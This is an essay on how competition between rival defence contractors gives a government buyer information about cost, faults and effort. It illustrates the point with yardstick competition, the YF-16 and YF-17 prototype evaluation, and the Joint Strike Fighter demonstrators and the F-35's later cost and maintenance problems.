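# Competition between rival contractors as a source of information for the buyer

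## How a rival can tell a buyer what it does not know

A government that buys a fighter engine or a spacecraft usually knows less about it than the firm that builds it. One way to learn more is to keep a second firm competing for the work. The United States Air Force had no second firm in the late 1970s, when Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for its new F-15 and F-16 fighters, the F100. The engine was stalling in flight and wearing out early. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a 1993 case study by Camm for the research organisation RAND, describes a long quarrel over who should pay for the repairs. Without another supplier, the Air Force had few ways to check Pratt & Whitney's account of what a repair would take.

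The usual argument for competition in government purchasing is that it lowers prices. US law favours competitive awards for major weapons, on the presumption that competition holds down the cost of development. Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Pentagon, found "virtually no direct evidence" for that presumption. The government awards hardly any large development contracts without competition, so there are few to compare with competitive ones, and costs grow so much after signing that the price of the original job is hard to isolate. This lack of evidence does not show that competition fails. Competition also gives the buyer information about prices and the goods themselves, and a buyer might pay for a second firm for that information alone. The buyer is the agency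 that pays for the work and has to judge it, including its program office, the engineers and contract staff who run the purchase.

### What the contractor knows

According to Dominy and colleagues, the contractor typically knows more about the technologies, the main design options and the manufacturing problems, while the Department of Defense knows more about the threats it faces and how much cost or delay it would accept for a given capability. The buyer is hurt most by not knowing what the job truly costs, where the product is likely to fail and how hard the firm is trying.

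Cost is harder to check than it looks, because a contractor's accounts show what it spent, not what the job needed. When the Air Force negotiated its yearly orders of the F-22 fighter, the Truth in Negotiations Act required Lockheed Martin to certify that its cost and pricing data were current, accurate and complete. But a firm with an inefficient production line and a firm with a difficult job can both report high costs accurately. The firm also learns before the buyer does when costs fall. Under a fixed-price contract it keeps whatever it saves, and Dominy and colleagues say the buyer usually waits one to two years to capture those savings.

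Faults are harder for the buyer to find, because many appear only after years of use. The designers know which parts have little margin for error and which conditions nobody tested, but an official who reads the test report learns only about the tests that were run.

A buyer can barely observe a contractor's effort. Unforeseen technical trouble and jumps in the price of materials can upset any large development, so a late delivery may be due to bad luck or weak effort, and the buyer cannot tell which. Spending is a poor guide too, because the invoices would look much the same whether the contractor put its best designers on the project or saved them for another one.

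A buyer with a single supplier can still write a tighter contract or supervise more closely. Dominy and colleagues doubt that either would help much, because no contract can cover every contingency, and direct management by the department is expensive and has many of the same limits as a contract.

### Four ways a rival informs the buyer

A firm in the same trade knows much that the buyer does not, and it wants the order. It can inform the buyer in four ways.

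- A comparative test puts rival products through the same tasks. Before choosing the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon paid teams led by Boeing and Lockheed to build demonstrator aircraft and show, among other things, a short take-off, a hover and a vertical landing.
- A priced commitment is what a firm will promise, and at what price, when a rival may take the order. In the 1983 contest between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to supply fighter engines, the warranty that went with the production contracts made both firms reveal fairly clearly how they expected their engines to perform in service, according to participants whose views Camm reports.
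- In a challenge, one rival names a specific fault in the other's product or in the buyer's evaluation. After Boeing protested against the award of an Air Force tanker contract to Northrop Grumman and its European partner, the government set the award aside.
- A fallback is a working alternative that lets the buyer act on its doubts about one supplier. Once General Electric had a suitable engine, the Air Force could answer poor service from Pratt & Whitney by giving General Electric more of the next order.

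An alternative supplier lets a buyer act on what it already knows, though it doesn't reveal anything new by itself. The Air Force knew that the F100 engine stalled, but it had no other supplier to turn to. Having an alternative probably also encourages officials to look for more facts, since nobody gains much from proving a fault that the agency can do nothing about.

The buyer has to trust the rival more in some cases than in others. If the buyer runs a test itself, it can rely on the result whichever firm it favours. A promise with a price attached deserves some belief because the firm loses money if the promise was rash. A challenge comes from a rival that wants to win and will leave out whatever does not help, so someone on the buyer's side has to check it. Economists have models of interested parties who choose what evidence to disclose in this way.

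Competition also costs the government and the rivals money. Seven teams entered the contest that produced the F-22, and each reportedly spent about $100 million of its own funds on its proposal. The government then paid Lockheed and Northrop about $700 million each to build prototypes. Northrop, which lost, wrote off $73 million in 1989 and $66 million in 1990. Firms accept such losses because the winner can expect many years of profitable production. If the expected profit is small or uncertain, a second firm may not bid, even if the contest is open to everyone. Dominy and colleagues do not consider a competition effective if it has only one realistic bidder, even if it meets the legal definition of competition.

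### Two suppliers, one job

Suppose that supplier A builds a radar and reports a cost of 120. The buyer cannot tell whether the radar was hard to build or A was wasteful. Supplier B then builds the same radar for 95. Write each firm's cost as the difficulty of the job, *D*, which is common to both, plus an excess of its own:

- cost of A: *D* + *a* = 120
- cost of B: *D* + *b* = 95

Subtracting one line from the other eliminates *D* and leaves *a* − *b* = 25. The buyer can therefore tell that A wasted at least 25 without knowing how hard the job was. If B wasted nothing, A wasted exactly 25, and if B wasted 10, A wasted 35.

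This all assumes that difficulty affects both firms' costs equally, but it doesn't always. The cost of each unit tends to fall as a factory builds more of them, a pattern the industry calls the learning curve, so a firm building its five-hundredth radar should have lower costs than a firm building its fiftieth, even if neither is wasteful. A buyer who can measure the difference can correct for it. If B's longer experience lowers its cost by 10, B's comparable cost is 105, and A has to explain the remaining gap of 15.

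Economists call the idea yardstick competition. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) started from the regulated monopoly, which has little incentive to reduce its costs. He proposed paying each firm a price that depends on the costs of identical firms. In the radar example, A would receive B's figure of 95, whatever A itself had spent, so A would bear the full cost of any waste and keep every saving. In Shleifer's model, each firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level, beyond which a further saving would cost more than it is worth. The scheme extends to firms that differ, provided the differences are observable. He compared it to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, which paid hospitals by diagnosis group.

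Now suppose that A and B both quote 100 for the next radar, because both assume that a new alloy will survive the heat. It will not, and the true cost is 140. The two quotes agree perfectly and both are 40 too low. The shared error drops out of the subtraction just as *D* did, so no comparison of A with B can expose it. Agreement between rivals tells the buyer something only if the two could have gone wrong separately. (Separate errors bring a trouble of their own, the winner's curse: the lowest bidder tends to be the one that most underestimated the cost.)

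Firms in one industry draw on the same published data and hire from the same pool of engineers, so they will share some assumptions even without colluding. Competition can also bias them in the same direction. Dominy and colleagues studied satellite programs, where a single contract usually covers both development and production, and concluded that competitors tended to propose radical innovations and optimistic schedules that later proved unachievable. A buyer who compared two such proposals could learn which was more optimistic, but not how far each was from what was achievable.

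### Where competition ends in a weapons purchase

A rival can inform the buyer only while it is still competing, which may be for just a short part of a major American weapons purchase. The armed service first decides what it needs and issues a request for proposals. Firms respond with written proposals, and the service awards a contract. By this point a program office usually manages the work, according to the National Research Council's *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012). The Congressional Research Service lists three formal gates, called milestones, each starting a new phase.

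- Milestone A starts technology maturation and risk reduction. Firms develop the new technologies that the weapon depends on and demonstrate them, sometimes in prototypes. Under the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance, this phase normally has several competing firms in it.
- Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, or full development. The contractor turns the concept into a detailed design, makes the tooling and builds test units that represent the production model. Most of the developmental testing takes place here, as the National Academies' *Overview of the Defense Milestone System* notes.
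- Milestone C starts production and deployment. The service buys the weapon in yearly lots, each normally under its own contract.

Competition usually ends with the award of the full development contract. Two firms, occasionally more, bid for it, and the winner then sells the yearly lots as the sole source for as long as 20 years. In 2019 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the department had awarded 67 percent of 183 major contracts, covering 82 major programs, without competition. So the buyer tends to lose the rival contractor at about the time when the main tests and the factory floor begin to produce hard facts. The wait for those facts is long, since major programs take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Rivals have also become harder to find. Eleven American firms could build fixed-wing combat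 aircraft in 1960, and by the late 1990s mergers had left three.

In some purchases, the buyer keeps a rival for longer. It can qualify a second firm to make the same weapon and have the two bid for each year's lot. Or a different product may turn out to be a close enough substitute. In 2005 a team that included the radio maker Harris lost the contest for one version of a new military radio. Harris kept developing its own radio, the Falcon III, at its own expense, and by 2011 the Army and the Marine Corps were buying it in large numbers. It did less than the official radio would have done, but it was available.

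In November 2025 the Pentagon ordered a change to the general pattern. Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025) describes a "two-to-production" standard, which requires at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program unless officials waive it. The same reform replaces analyses of alternatives, the formal studies that compare possible solutions, with competitive prototyping. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*, the standard keeps competing suppliers at least up to initial production, so it may not change how the many later lots are bought. A second source also costs more up front, and its bids are not always informative. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, a game-theory analysis from a Washington think tank, shows that some ways of dividing an order lead firms to bid higher.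 A firm that will get a large share even if it loses has less reason to offer its lowest price.

The Pentagon also claims in its strategy that competitive pressure will control cost and quality even without intrusive cost accounting. A critic quoted by the Arms Control Association replied that without such standards the government could not meaningfully challenge contractors who overcharge. The critic is right about yardstick competition, since the buyer cannot compare two contractors without trustworthy cost figures for both. Competing fixed-price bids require less accounting because each firm risks its own money on its figure, but this protects the buyer only while there is a second bidder.

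To establish whether rivalry informed the buyer in a particular purchase, it helps to ask what the buyer did not know, which rival revealed it, and who had to understand it. Sometimes the buyer had the fact all along and lacked only a way to act on it. The buyer's own tests and auditors also find things, and competition should get no credit for those. The buyer also needs people who can interpret what a rival reveals. In *Are Management Problems In The Acquisition Of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines Being Corrected?* (1980), GAO found that the Air Force and the Navy still lacked complete standards, data and analytical procedures for weighing an engine's durability against its performance and cost. Even if a second engine maker had given them a full set of endurance results, someone in the program office would still have needed to know how to judge them.

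## The YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, 1972 to 1975

The Air Force of the early 1970s had people who knew how to judge a fighter, and the Lightweight Fighter program gave them two prototypes to compare, the General Dynamics YF-16 and the Northrop YF-17. Pilots tested both on the same tasks in 1974, and in January 1975 the Air Force chose the YF-16, which became the F-16.

### A short request and no promise to buy

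The program came out of an argument inside the Air Force. Most of its leaders wanted high top speed and sophisticated weapons, and they got them in the large and expensive F-15. A small group nicknamed the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, cheap aircraft that could turn and accelerate hard. They relied on energy-manoeuvrability theory, a way of comparing aircraft that Major John Boyd and the mathematician Thomas Christie had worked out. Its central quantity is the power an aircraft has to spare, at a given speed and height, for each pound it weighs:

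spare power per pound = speed × (thrust − drag) ÷ weight

A fighter with more spare power can climb or accelerate faster, or turn more tightly without slowing down. Extra weight hurts performance because it spreads the same power over more pounds and requires more lift, which adds drag.

In January 1972 the Air Force asked nine firms for designs. According to *Combat Relevant Task* (Scrogham, 2014), a history written for the Air Force Test Center, the request was much shorter than usual, and it set performance goals but left the design to the firms. The target price was $3 million per aircraft in 1972 dollars, assuming 300 aircraft over three years. The Air Force did not commit to producing any of them, which, according to Scrogham, muted objections from people who feared that a cheap fighter would take money from the F-15.

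Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed and Ling-Temco-Vought answered with one design each, and Northrop with two. The Air Force allowed 50 pages of technical data and 10 pages on cost, where 250 pages had been routine. It also tested scale models in a NASA wind tunnel to check the firms' figures for lift and drag. Lieutenant Colonel James Rider, a test pilot who sat on the selection team and later directed the flight tests, read all the proposals in one day. He recalled that the team had little to do with the cost figures. In April 1972 the Air Force chose General Dynamics and Northrop to build two prototypes each, for about $38 million per firm.

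According to some accounts of the program, Boeing's design led the first ranking of the paper proposals. Scrogham, who interviewed Rider at length, gives no ranking, so the claim is uncertain. Nobody built the Boeing aircraft, so even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the evaluators misjudged the designs. Comparing each finalist's flight results with its maker's predictions is a better check on paper judgements. The YF-16 generally did better than General Dynamics had predicted, while the YF-17 fell short of some of Northrop's predictions. When two designs look close on paper, errors in opposite directions like these can easily put them in the wrong order.

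### Making the two aircraft comparable

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition* (2016), the original plan was to test each aircraft independently for a year from its first flight, not to hold a contest between them. The plan called for 300 hours of flying, divided equally among company pilots, Air Force test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and combat pilots from Tactical Air Command, which would operate any fighter the service bought. The combat pilots had no training in flight testing. Rider had taught at the test pilot school, so he trained them himself, which annoyed some of his colleagues at Edwards.

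Both aircraft had to attempt the same imaginary mission, which the Air Force called the Combat Relevant Tasks. The aircraft took off with full internal fuel, two missiles and 500 rounds of ammunition. It then had to:

- make four sustained turns at Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound) and three at Mach 1.2, all at 30,000 feet
- accelerate from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.6
- use up both missiles and half the ammunition
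- climb from 20,000 feet to its best cruising height and fly 500 nautical miles
- keep enough fuel to circle for 20 minutes at sea level

Each fighter had to fly the whole mission on one load of fuel, so one that turned very well but burned too much fuel doing it would fail at the end.

The test pilots and engineers had to turn this list into flights. Rider's team met in small rooms with representatives of the firms, covered the walls with butcher paper and planned every flight. Everyone expected to depart from the plan, and they did by about the third flight. The engineers also worked with both firms on common flying techniques and methods of analysis, so that the two aircraft's turn rates would be comparable. They installed a navigation system from a Boeing 747 to measure angles and rates in flight, and it gave them data at once instead of weeks later.

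A separate team worked on each aircraft, and only a few people had access to both sets of data. Rider and Lieutenant Colonel Maurice Johnston of Tactical Air Command flew both types about equally. According to Scrogham, most of the other pilots specialised in one, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the groups of test pilots eventually rotated between the two. The prototypes never flew mock combat against each other, and they flew together only once, for a photograph. The YF-16 instead flew mock combat against fighters already in service, such as the F-4E Phantom.

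In April 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger turned the demonstration into a competition for a production order. In *To Fly a Falcon*, a National War College paper on the politics of the purchase, McAllister (1992) says the decision was rushed because Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway were looking for a common replacement for their ageing F-104 fighters. An American choice by January 1975 would let the winner compete for that order.

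The change hurt Northrop most. The YF-16 had been flying since early in the year, but the YF-17 did not fly until 9 June, so Northrop got about six months of testing instead of twelve. Rider borrowed tanker aircraft from the Air National Guard to speed up the testing, and on some days he refuelled in the air 12 to 15 times. With the tankers, his pilots could also fly each task on both aircraft on the same day and in the same air, so differences in weather did not affect the comparison. The YF-17s flew 288 times for 342 hours, as one of their test engineers remembered it, compared with 330 flights and 417 hours for the YF-16s. The early deadline therefore probably reduced Northrop's time to fix problems more than its flying time.

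Rider recalled that General Dynamics let the Air Force hear everything its pilots reported, while Northrop's pilots gave vague reports at Edwards and then held private meetings at the company's plant. He noted that Northrop's test group belonged to its marketing department. This difference in openness would have mattered a great deal if the Air Force had depended on company pilots for its results, but Air Force pilots were flying the same aircraft with Air Force instruments on board.

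### What the flights measured

*Lightweight Fighters (Navy & Air Force), 1974-75 (5)*, a folder of Pentagon review papers from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, compares the YF-16's results with the goals the Pentagon set in 1972 and with the minimums the Air Force required when it asked for production proposals in 1974.

| Measure | Goal, November 1972 | Required, September 1974 | YF-16 in flight |
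|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained turn at Mach 1.2 (degrees per second) | 7.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Sustained turn at Mach 0.9 (degrees per second) | 9.6 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Acceleration from Mach 0.9 to 1.6 (seconds) | 50 | 80 | 66 |
| Hardest controlled turn at Mach 0.8 (multiples of gravity) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Combat radius (nautical miles) | 500 | 500 | 648 |

When Air Force Secretary John McLucas announced the choice, he said that the YF-16 had met all its performance goals. That was true of the 1974 requirements. The YF-16 turned less tightly than the 1972 goals called for and took 16 seconds longer to accelerate, though it flew much farther. The Air Force told the Pentagon's reviewers that it had based the F-16's goals partly on the prototype's test results. Testing had shown which of the 1972 goals a light fighter could reach, which nobody could have known in 1972. This was one of the more useful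 things the Air Force learned, although using the results to set goals looks a little like changing the goals to fit the aircraft.

The second aircraft helped here. With only the YF-16 to go on, the Air Force could not have told whether 50 seconds was unrealistic or General Dynamics had done a poor job. McLucas said that the YF-16 was better than the YF-17 in acceleration, turn rate, agility and endurance. If so, Northrop's quite different design missed the 50-second goal as well, which suggests that the goal was at fault. (The evidence is not conclusive, since both firms were working with the engine technology of the same few years.)

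Endurance seems to have mattered most. The YF-16 could complete all the Combat Relevant Tasks, but the YF-17 could not. Rider remembered that the YF-17 needed fuel very soon after going supersonic. Another six months of testing would probably not have fixed this problem, because it came from the design.

The YF-17 handled well. It stayed under control at steep angles to the airflow, where fighters often go out of control, and its two General Electric engines gave almost no trouble. Rider called it "a piece of cake" to fly. The YF-16 demanded more attention, especially in landing, because it still had enough lift to fly at touchdown speed. It could also go out of control when rolling at steep angles, and its brakes overheated. The YF-17 had serious faults too, including the loss of two canopies and ruptured fuel cells. Sources disagree even on the YF-17's top speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine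 reports that it exceeded Mach 2, but Rider said that it never really could, although Northrop's chief test pilot repeatedly ran it out of fuel trying.

Rider and Johnston had five minutes each to present all this to the officials making the selection. Rider recalled that the pilots agreed the YF-16 was better for the mission, but did not agree that it was nicer to fly. According to McAllister, Schlesinger gave the YF-16's single engine as one of the main reasons for the choice, because it would save about $300 million in fuel over 15 years compared with a twin-engined fighter. That engine, the F100, later developed faults in service.

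### What flying added to analysis

Some of what the Air Force learned was also new to the builders, who therefore could not have disclosed it beforehand. The YF-16 was deliberately unstable, which made it more agile, and only its electronic flight controls kept it flyable at subsonic speeds. General Dynamics' engineers were not certain this would work. Phil Oestricher, the company's chief test pilot, recalled that they had spaced the internal frames so that they could move the wing back and make the aircraft stable if the idea failed.

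The YF-16's engine also stuck at idle five or six times, once while Rider was flying low over the base. Investigators found aluminium shavings in the fuel control, left there when the manufacturer cut its channels. Analysing a design doesn't reveal a fault of that kind. Richard Wood, one of the test engineers, said the technologies themselves held few surprises because his colleagues had studied both aircraft closely before they arrived.

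Still, flight testing a single prototype would have exposed the shavings and shown that an unstable fighter could fly. The YF-17 showed how well another firm could meet the same request. It also made the choice easier to defend, since the Air Force could point to tasks that one aircraft completed and the other did not.

Comparing two whole aircraft doesn't reveal which feature made the difference. The YF-16's seat tilted back 30 degrees and the YF-17's only 17, and the pilots argued fiercely over which helped them more in hard turns. The Air Force tested four of them in a centrifuge, but the results were inconclusive. Northrop then wedged timber under a pilot's feet to imitate the YF-16's raised heel position. He thought it helped a little in the turns, but he couldn't keep his feet off the brakes, and a tyre blew on landing.

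### What the prototypes could not show

Neither firm's prototypes had a radar, and only one of each firm's two aircraft had a gun. In early 1975 the Air Force proposed to develop a fighter with a radar, equipment for attacking ground targets, stronger landing gear, a fuselage ten inches longer and 20 square feet more lifting surface. These changes made the prototypes a poor guide to the new aircraft's aerodynamics. In March 1975 the Pentagon's deputy director for testing judged the flights fully adequate for starting full development, but noted that the Air Force could not use the modified prototypes to test high angles of attack or the carrying of weapons.

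The tests were more helpful about weight. They showed how much added equipment would hurt performance, though they could not predict how much the Air Force would add. Another 2,000 pounds would lengthen the climb to 45,000 feet by 19 percent and the acceleration from Mach 0.9 to 1.6 by 11 percent. Pentagon reviewers, alarmed at the weight the F-16 had already gained, wanted to take at least 1,000 pounds off.

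The production cost still had to be estimated. The original target, restated in 1975 dollars for a run of 650 aircraft, was $3.16 million each. By early 1975 the Air Force estimated $4.69 million and the Pentagon's cost analysts estimated $4.92 million, both roughly 50 percent above the target. Building the prototypes had shown what the materials for a YF-16 cost, and both groups started from that figure. The Air Force then assumed that the materials cost per aircraft would fall by 5 percent each time output doubled, while the analysts assumed about 11 percent. Output would double about eight times between the second aircraft and the 650th, so the materials cost would fall to about 65 percent of the starting figure under the Air Force's assumption and about 38 percent under the analysts'. The two airframe totals were close only because the Air Force assumed much less labour.

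After General Dynamics won, no rival held the F-16's price down in the usual way. The Air Force told reviewers that the F-15 would give the firm a considerable incentive to control costs. There is some support for this in McAllister, who mentions reports that McDonnell Douglas, which made the F-15, offered to cut its price to near the F-16's if the Air Force bought more F-15s instead. But Pentagon insiders maintained that the F-16's price never rose above about two-thirds of the F-15's, so the threat was probably not strong.

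The prototypes gave only weak evidence about maintenance, because the firms maintained their own aircraft during the tests and most of the electronics were missing. Both prototypes were reliable, and a YF-16 once flew six times in a day. The Pentagon's analysts expected maintenance for an F-16 squadron to cost $7.1 million a year, against $9.0 million for the F-4E and $10.4 million for the F-15. They warned that the cost could rise towards that of the older fighters if the radar, which two other firms were still competing to supply, had problems.

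### The Navy chooses the other aircraft

On 2 May 1975, less than four months after the YF-17 lost, the Navy chose a fighter derived from it. According to McAllister, Congress had told the Navy to buy a version of whichever aircraft the Air Force selected. But the Navy judged the F-16 version unsuitable for carriers. It preferred two engines because a pilot who lost one over the sea would have a better chance of getting back. The YF-16 would also have needed a slower landing approach and a stronger fuselage and landing gear, all of which would have added weight.

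The flight results had not changed between January and May. The Air Force valued a single engine because it saved fuel, while the Navy wanted a second engine even though it used more. An aircraft that tends to float at touchdown is also a smaller problem on a long desert runway than on a ship. The tests could establish how each aircraft performed, but the ranking depended on how much each buyer cared about each result.

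The Navy, however, was comparing proposals for heavily modified versions that nobody had flown, so its decision was not a second judgment of the same two aircraft. Northrop had also brought in McDonnell Douglas, an experienced builder of carrier aircraft, to lead its bid. The resulting F/A-18 had bigger engines, a larger nose and heavier landing gear than the YF-17. Northrop planned to sell a land-based version itself but found no buyers.

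## The Joint Strike Fighter demonstrators and what they left untested

In the Lightweight Fighter program, Air Force pilots flew both aircraft through the same tasks. The Air Force set no common mission for its next fighter contest, and in 1990 it let the teams led by Lockheed and Northrop largely decide what to show with their prototypes, the YF-22 and the YF-23. Company pilots flew many of the tests. For example, a McDonnell Douglas pilot was the first to take the YF-23 past the speed of sound, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *YF-23 Flashback*. Lockheed's team launched missiles and flew hard manoeuvres that Northrop's team did not, as The National Interest's *F-22 Raptor vs. YF-23* recounts. The Air Force then had to guess whether the YF-23 would have struggled with them or Northrop had thought them not worth the flying time.

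The Air Force chose the YF-22 in April 1991. According to Lorell's RAND history, *The U.S. Combat Aircraft Industry, 1909-2000* (2003), the Air Force reportedly considered both prototypes outstanding, but found the YF-22 more balanced and preferred Lockheed's industrial team. Flight tests could not assess the quality of the team. The National Interest reports that Lockheed's better record of managing projects counted in its favour, and that the F-22 then ran late and over budget. Northrop might have done no better, but the prototypes gave the Air Force little help in judging which firm would manage the work well.

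### What the contracts asked for

The Joint Strike Fighter was supposed to serve three armed services with three versions of one design. The Air Force wanted a conventional fighter, the Navy one that could land on carriers, and the Marine Corps one that could take off from a short strip and land vertically, as its Harriers did. In November 1996 the Pentagon picked Boeing to build two X-32 demonstrators and Lockheed Martin to build two X-35s. Birkler, Bower and colleagues valued the American and British orders at about $300 billion in *Competition and Innovation in the U.S. Fixed-Wing Military Aircraft Industry* (2003). The Pentagon planned no other major new military aircraft, and according to Lorell both firms feared that the loser would have to leave the combat aircraft business.

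The demonstration contracts ran for 51 months and cost $2.2 billion, including one for Pratt & Whitney to supply the engines. Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists what each firm had to demonstrate:

- that the three versions could share parts and be assembled from common modules
- short take-off, hover, vertical landing, and the transition between hovering and ordinary flight
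- good handling at the low speed of a carrier approach

The firms instead used simulations to explore how well their designs would fight. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal while the demonstrators were still being built, wrote that both designs had already fought in thousands of simulations, with hundreds more planned before the services settled their requirements in late 1999. Boeing and Lockheed were therefore building aircraft to requirements that could still change.

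Boeing's X-32A first flew in September 2000 and tested conventional flight and carrier approaches. The X-32B, which Boeing built for vertical landing, followed in March 2001. Lockheed flew the X-35A in October 2000 and the X-35C, with a larger wing for carrier landings, in December. It then fitted the X-35A with a vertical-landing system and renamed it the X-35B.

### Two ways to land vertically

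A hovering aircraft gets no lift from its wings, so its engine must support its whole weight. Boeing used direct lift, much as the Harrier does. Valves sent the engine's exhaust straight down through nozzles near the middle of the aircraft. Lockheed put a large fan behind the cockpit and drove it from the engine through a shaft, a clutch and a gearbox. The fan blew cool air down at the front while a swivelling nozzle directed the exhaust down at the back.

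The fan had an advantage that follows from simple physics. If an engine accelerates *m* kilograms of still air each second to a speed *v*, then:

- thrust = *m* × *v*
- power = ½ × *m* × *v*²
- so thrust = 2 × power ÷ *v*

For the same power, a jet that is half as fast gives twice the thrust, but it has to move four times as much air. A big fan can do this, but it is heavy and does nothing useful once the aircraft is flying forwards. It also needs a clutch that can transmit more than 25,000 horsepower without slipping or burning out.

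On paper, there was a reasonable case for each design. Boeing's had fewer moving parts, and Harriers had been landing that way for 30 years. Lockheed's was expected to produce more thrust, but no fighter had ever used such a fan. Engineers could calculate the thrust of either system fairly well, but it was much harder to predict what would happen near the ground, where hot exhaust hits the runway, spreads out and rises again. If the engine draws in that gas, it loses thrust when the pilot needs it most, and it may stall.

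Boeing blew a sheet of cooler air beneath the X-32B to keep the exhaust away from the intake, but hot gas still got in and briefly stalled the engine during a vertical landing. The aircraft was also short of thrust for its weight. *Boeing X-32*, an entry in an online aircraft reference, describes an original intake that slid forward to let in more air at low speed. Boeing removed some parts to lighten the aircraft for the vertical-landing trials, so it showed supersonic flight and vertical landing in separate configurations.

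The first hovers provided little basis for comparing the two aircraft. Lewis, also reporting for FlightGlobal, wrote that they took place a day apart in June 2001. The X-35B rose and landed over a pit at Palmdale, California, 2,430 feet above sea level, and the X-32B slowed to a hover 200 feet above Patuxent River, Maryland. A hover pit carries exhaust away from the aircraft, and at 200 feet little of it comes back up, so neither flight was a demanding test of how the aircraft coped with hot exhaust. Lockheed's X-35B also hovered under harsher conditions, because on a standard day the air at Palmdale is about 7 percent thinner than at sea level, which reduces engine thrust.

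On 20 July 2001 the X-35B made a short take-off, flew faster than sound and landed vertically in a single flight, which the X-32B never did. Boeing could only promise that its production aircraft would do the same. This doesn't prove that direct lift could not have worked, since a lighter aircraft might have had thrust to spare. But the Pentagon now knew that Lockheed's system worked with a margin and that Boeing's, so far, did not. The Federation of American Scientists' *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* gives the lift fan as the main reason Lockheed won in October 2001.

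Boeing also had to change its design after it had begun building the X-32s, because the Navy asked for better manoeuvrability and a heavier payload than the thick delta wing could provide. The new design had a different wing and a separate tail, but it came too late to change the demonstrators. The Pentagon therefore saw only the old design fly and had to assess the new one from a proposal. Lockheed's proposed fighter was much closer to the X-35, though its nose was slightly longer to make room for electronics.

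### What neither aircraft carried

Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments & Milestones* pointed out at the time that neither firm was flying a prototype of the aircraft it proposed to build. Boeing called its aircraft a concept vehicle and Lockheed called its own a demonstrator. Much of a working fighter was missing from both:

- **Mission software and sensors.** Neither aircraft carried the radar, the other sensors and the software that would combine their data into one picture for the pilot. The firms tried out parts of these systems in laboratories and aboard converted airliners.
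- **Weapons.** Neither aircraft fired a missile or dropped a bomb.
- **Production structure.** The X-35s had no weapons bays and used landing gear from older aircraft. Neither firm had to show that a factory could build its airframe in quantity, or at what weight.
- **Maintenance.** The firms' own staff looked after the aircraft for a few months. No squadron mechanic had to repair one with whatever spare parts were in the store.

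### The F-35's later troubles

The first serious problem was weight. By 2004 engineers had found that the vertical-landing version would be about 2,200 pounds too heavy. Extra weight matters more in this version than in other fighters because it could stop the aircraft from hovering or force the pilot to dump fuel and weapons before landing. Lockheed removed about 2,700 pounds by thinning the skin, shrinking the weapons bay and redesigning joints, and the program lost more than a year.

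A fuller prototype would very probably have revealed the excess weight, since its builders could have weighed the real structure. It might not even have had to fly, because Lockheed found the excess during detailed design, two years before the first F-35 flew. Paying both firms to take their structural drawings further before the choice might have exposed the problem and cost less than a second round of aircraft.

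The three versions also shared fewer parts than promised. Both companies had claimed that roughly 80 percent of the airframe and electronics would be common to all three, and turning the X-35A into the X-35B seemed to support the claim. In 2016 the program's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, put the real figure at 20 to 25 percent. Comparing the rivals could not have revealed the error because both made the same claim. Detailed designs for all three versions probably would have revealed it, because each service's needs required different changes to the structure.

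Costs grew enormously. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the latest of the agency's annual reviews of production and modernisation to reach the public, gives these estimates in billions of dollars, without adjusting for inflation:

| | October 2001 | March 2012 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.4 | 55.2 | 87.4 |
| Procurement | 196.6 | 335.7 | 393.8 |
| Total, with military construction | 233.0 | 395.7 | 485.2 |

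GAO blames most of the earlier growth on the Pentagon committing to the design before it knew enough about it, and then buying production aircraft while still developing and testing them. A fuller prototype would have helped with the first problem, but the second was the Pentagon's choice. Production began in 2006, the year of the F-35's first flight, and the original development program did not end until March 2024. Aircraft built in between had to be modified when testing found faults. Some of the latest growth comes from upgrades that the Pentagon added later, which should not be counted against the 2001 contest.

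It is harder to say what a prototype would have revealed about software. An early prototype with real sensors might have shown that combining their data would take longer than the schedule allowed, though a year of flying would have tested only a small part of that work. It could not have revealed anything about the present delays, which centre on Technology Refresh 3, a $1.9 billion set of new computers and software that the program began long after the contest. GAO found that the supplier had delivered the main processor late and with defects because the design was immature, and that the software was unstable. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Block 4, the wider upgrade that depends on the new computers, will arrive at least five years late and with fewer capabilities than planned.

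GAO also reports that the aircraft needs more electrical power and cooling than the program first projected. The engine works harder to supply them and wears out sooner, which adds an estimated $38 billion to the cost of owning the fleet. A prototype full of working electronics could have revealed part of the shortfall, but not the part caused by equipment added later. Having two airframe makers did not help much with this problem, since both demonstrators flew with Pratt & Whitney engines and the Pentagon later cancelled the F-35's second engine.

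A prototype would have helped least in predicting maintenance problems. From 2021 to 2025, the share of time that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The share of time that they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 drop to software delays on new aircraft, scarce parts and corrosion. Corrosion takes years to appear, and parts shortages depend on how many parts the Pentagon orders and how fast suppliers can make them. Even a complete prototype flown hard for a year would have given only hints of these problems.

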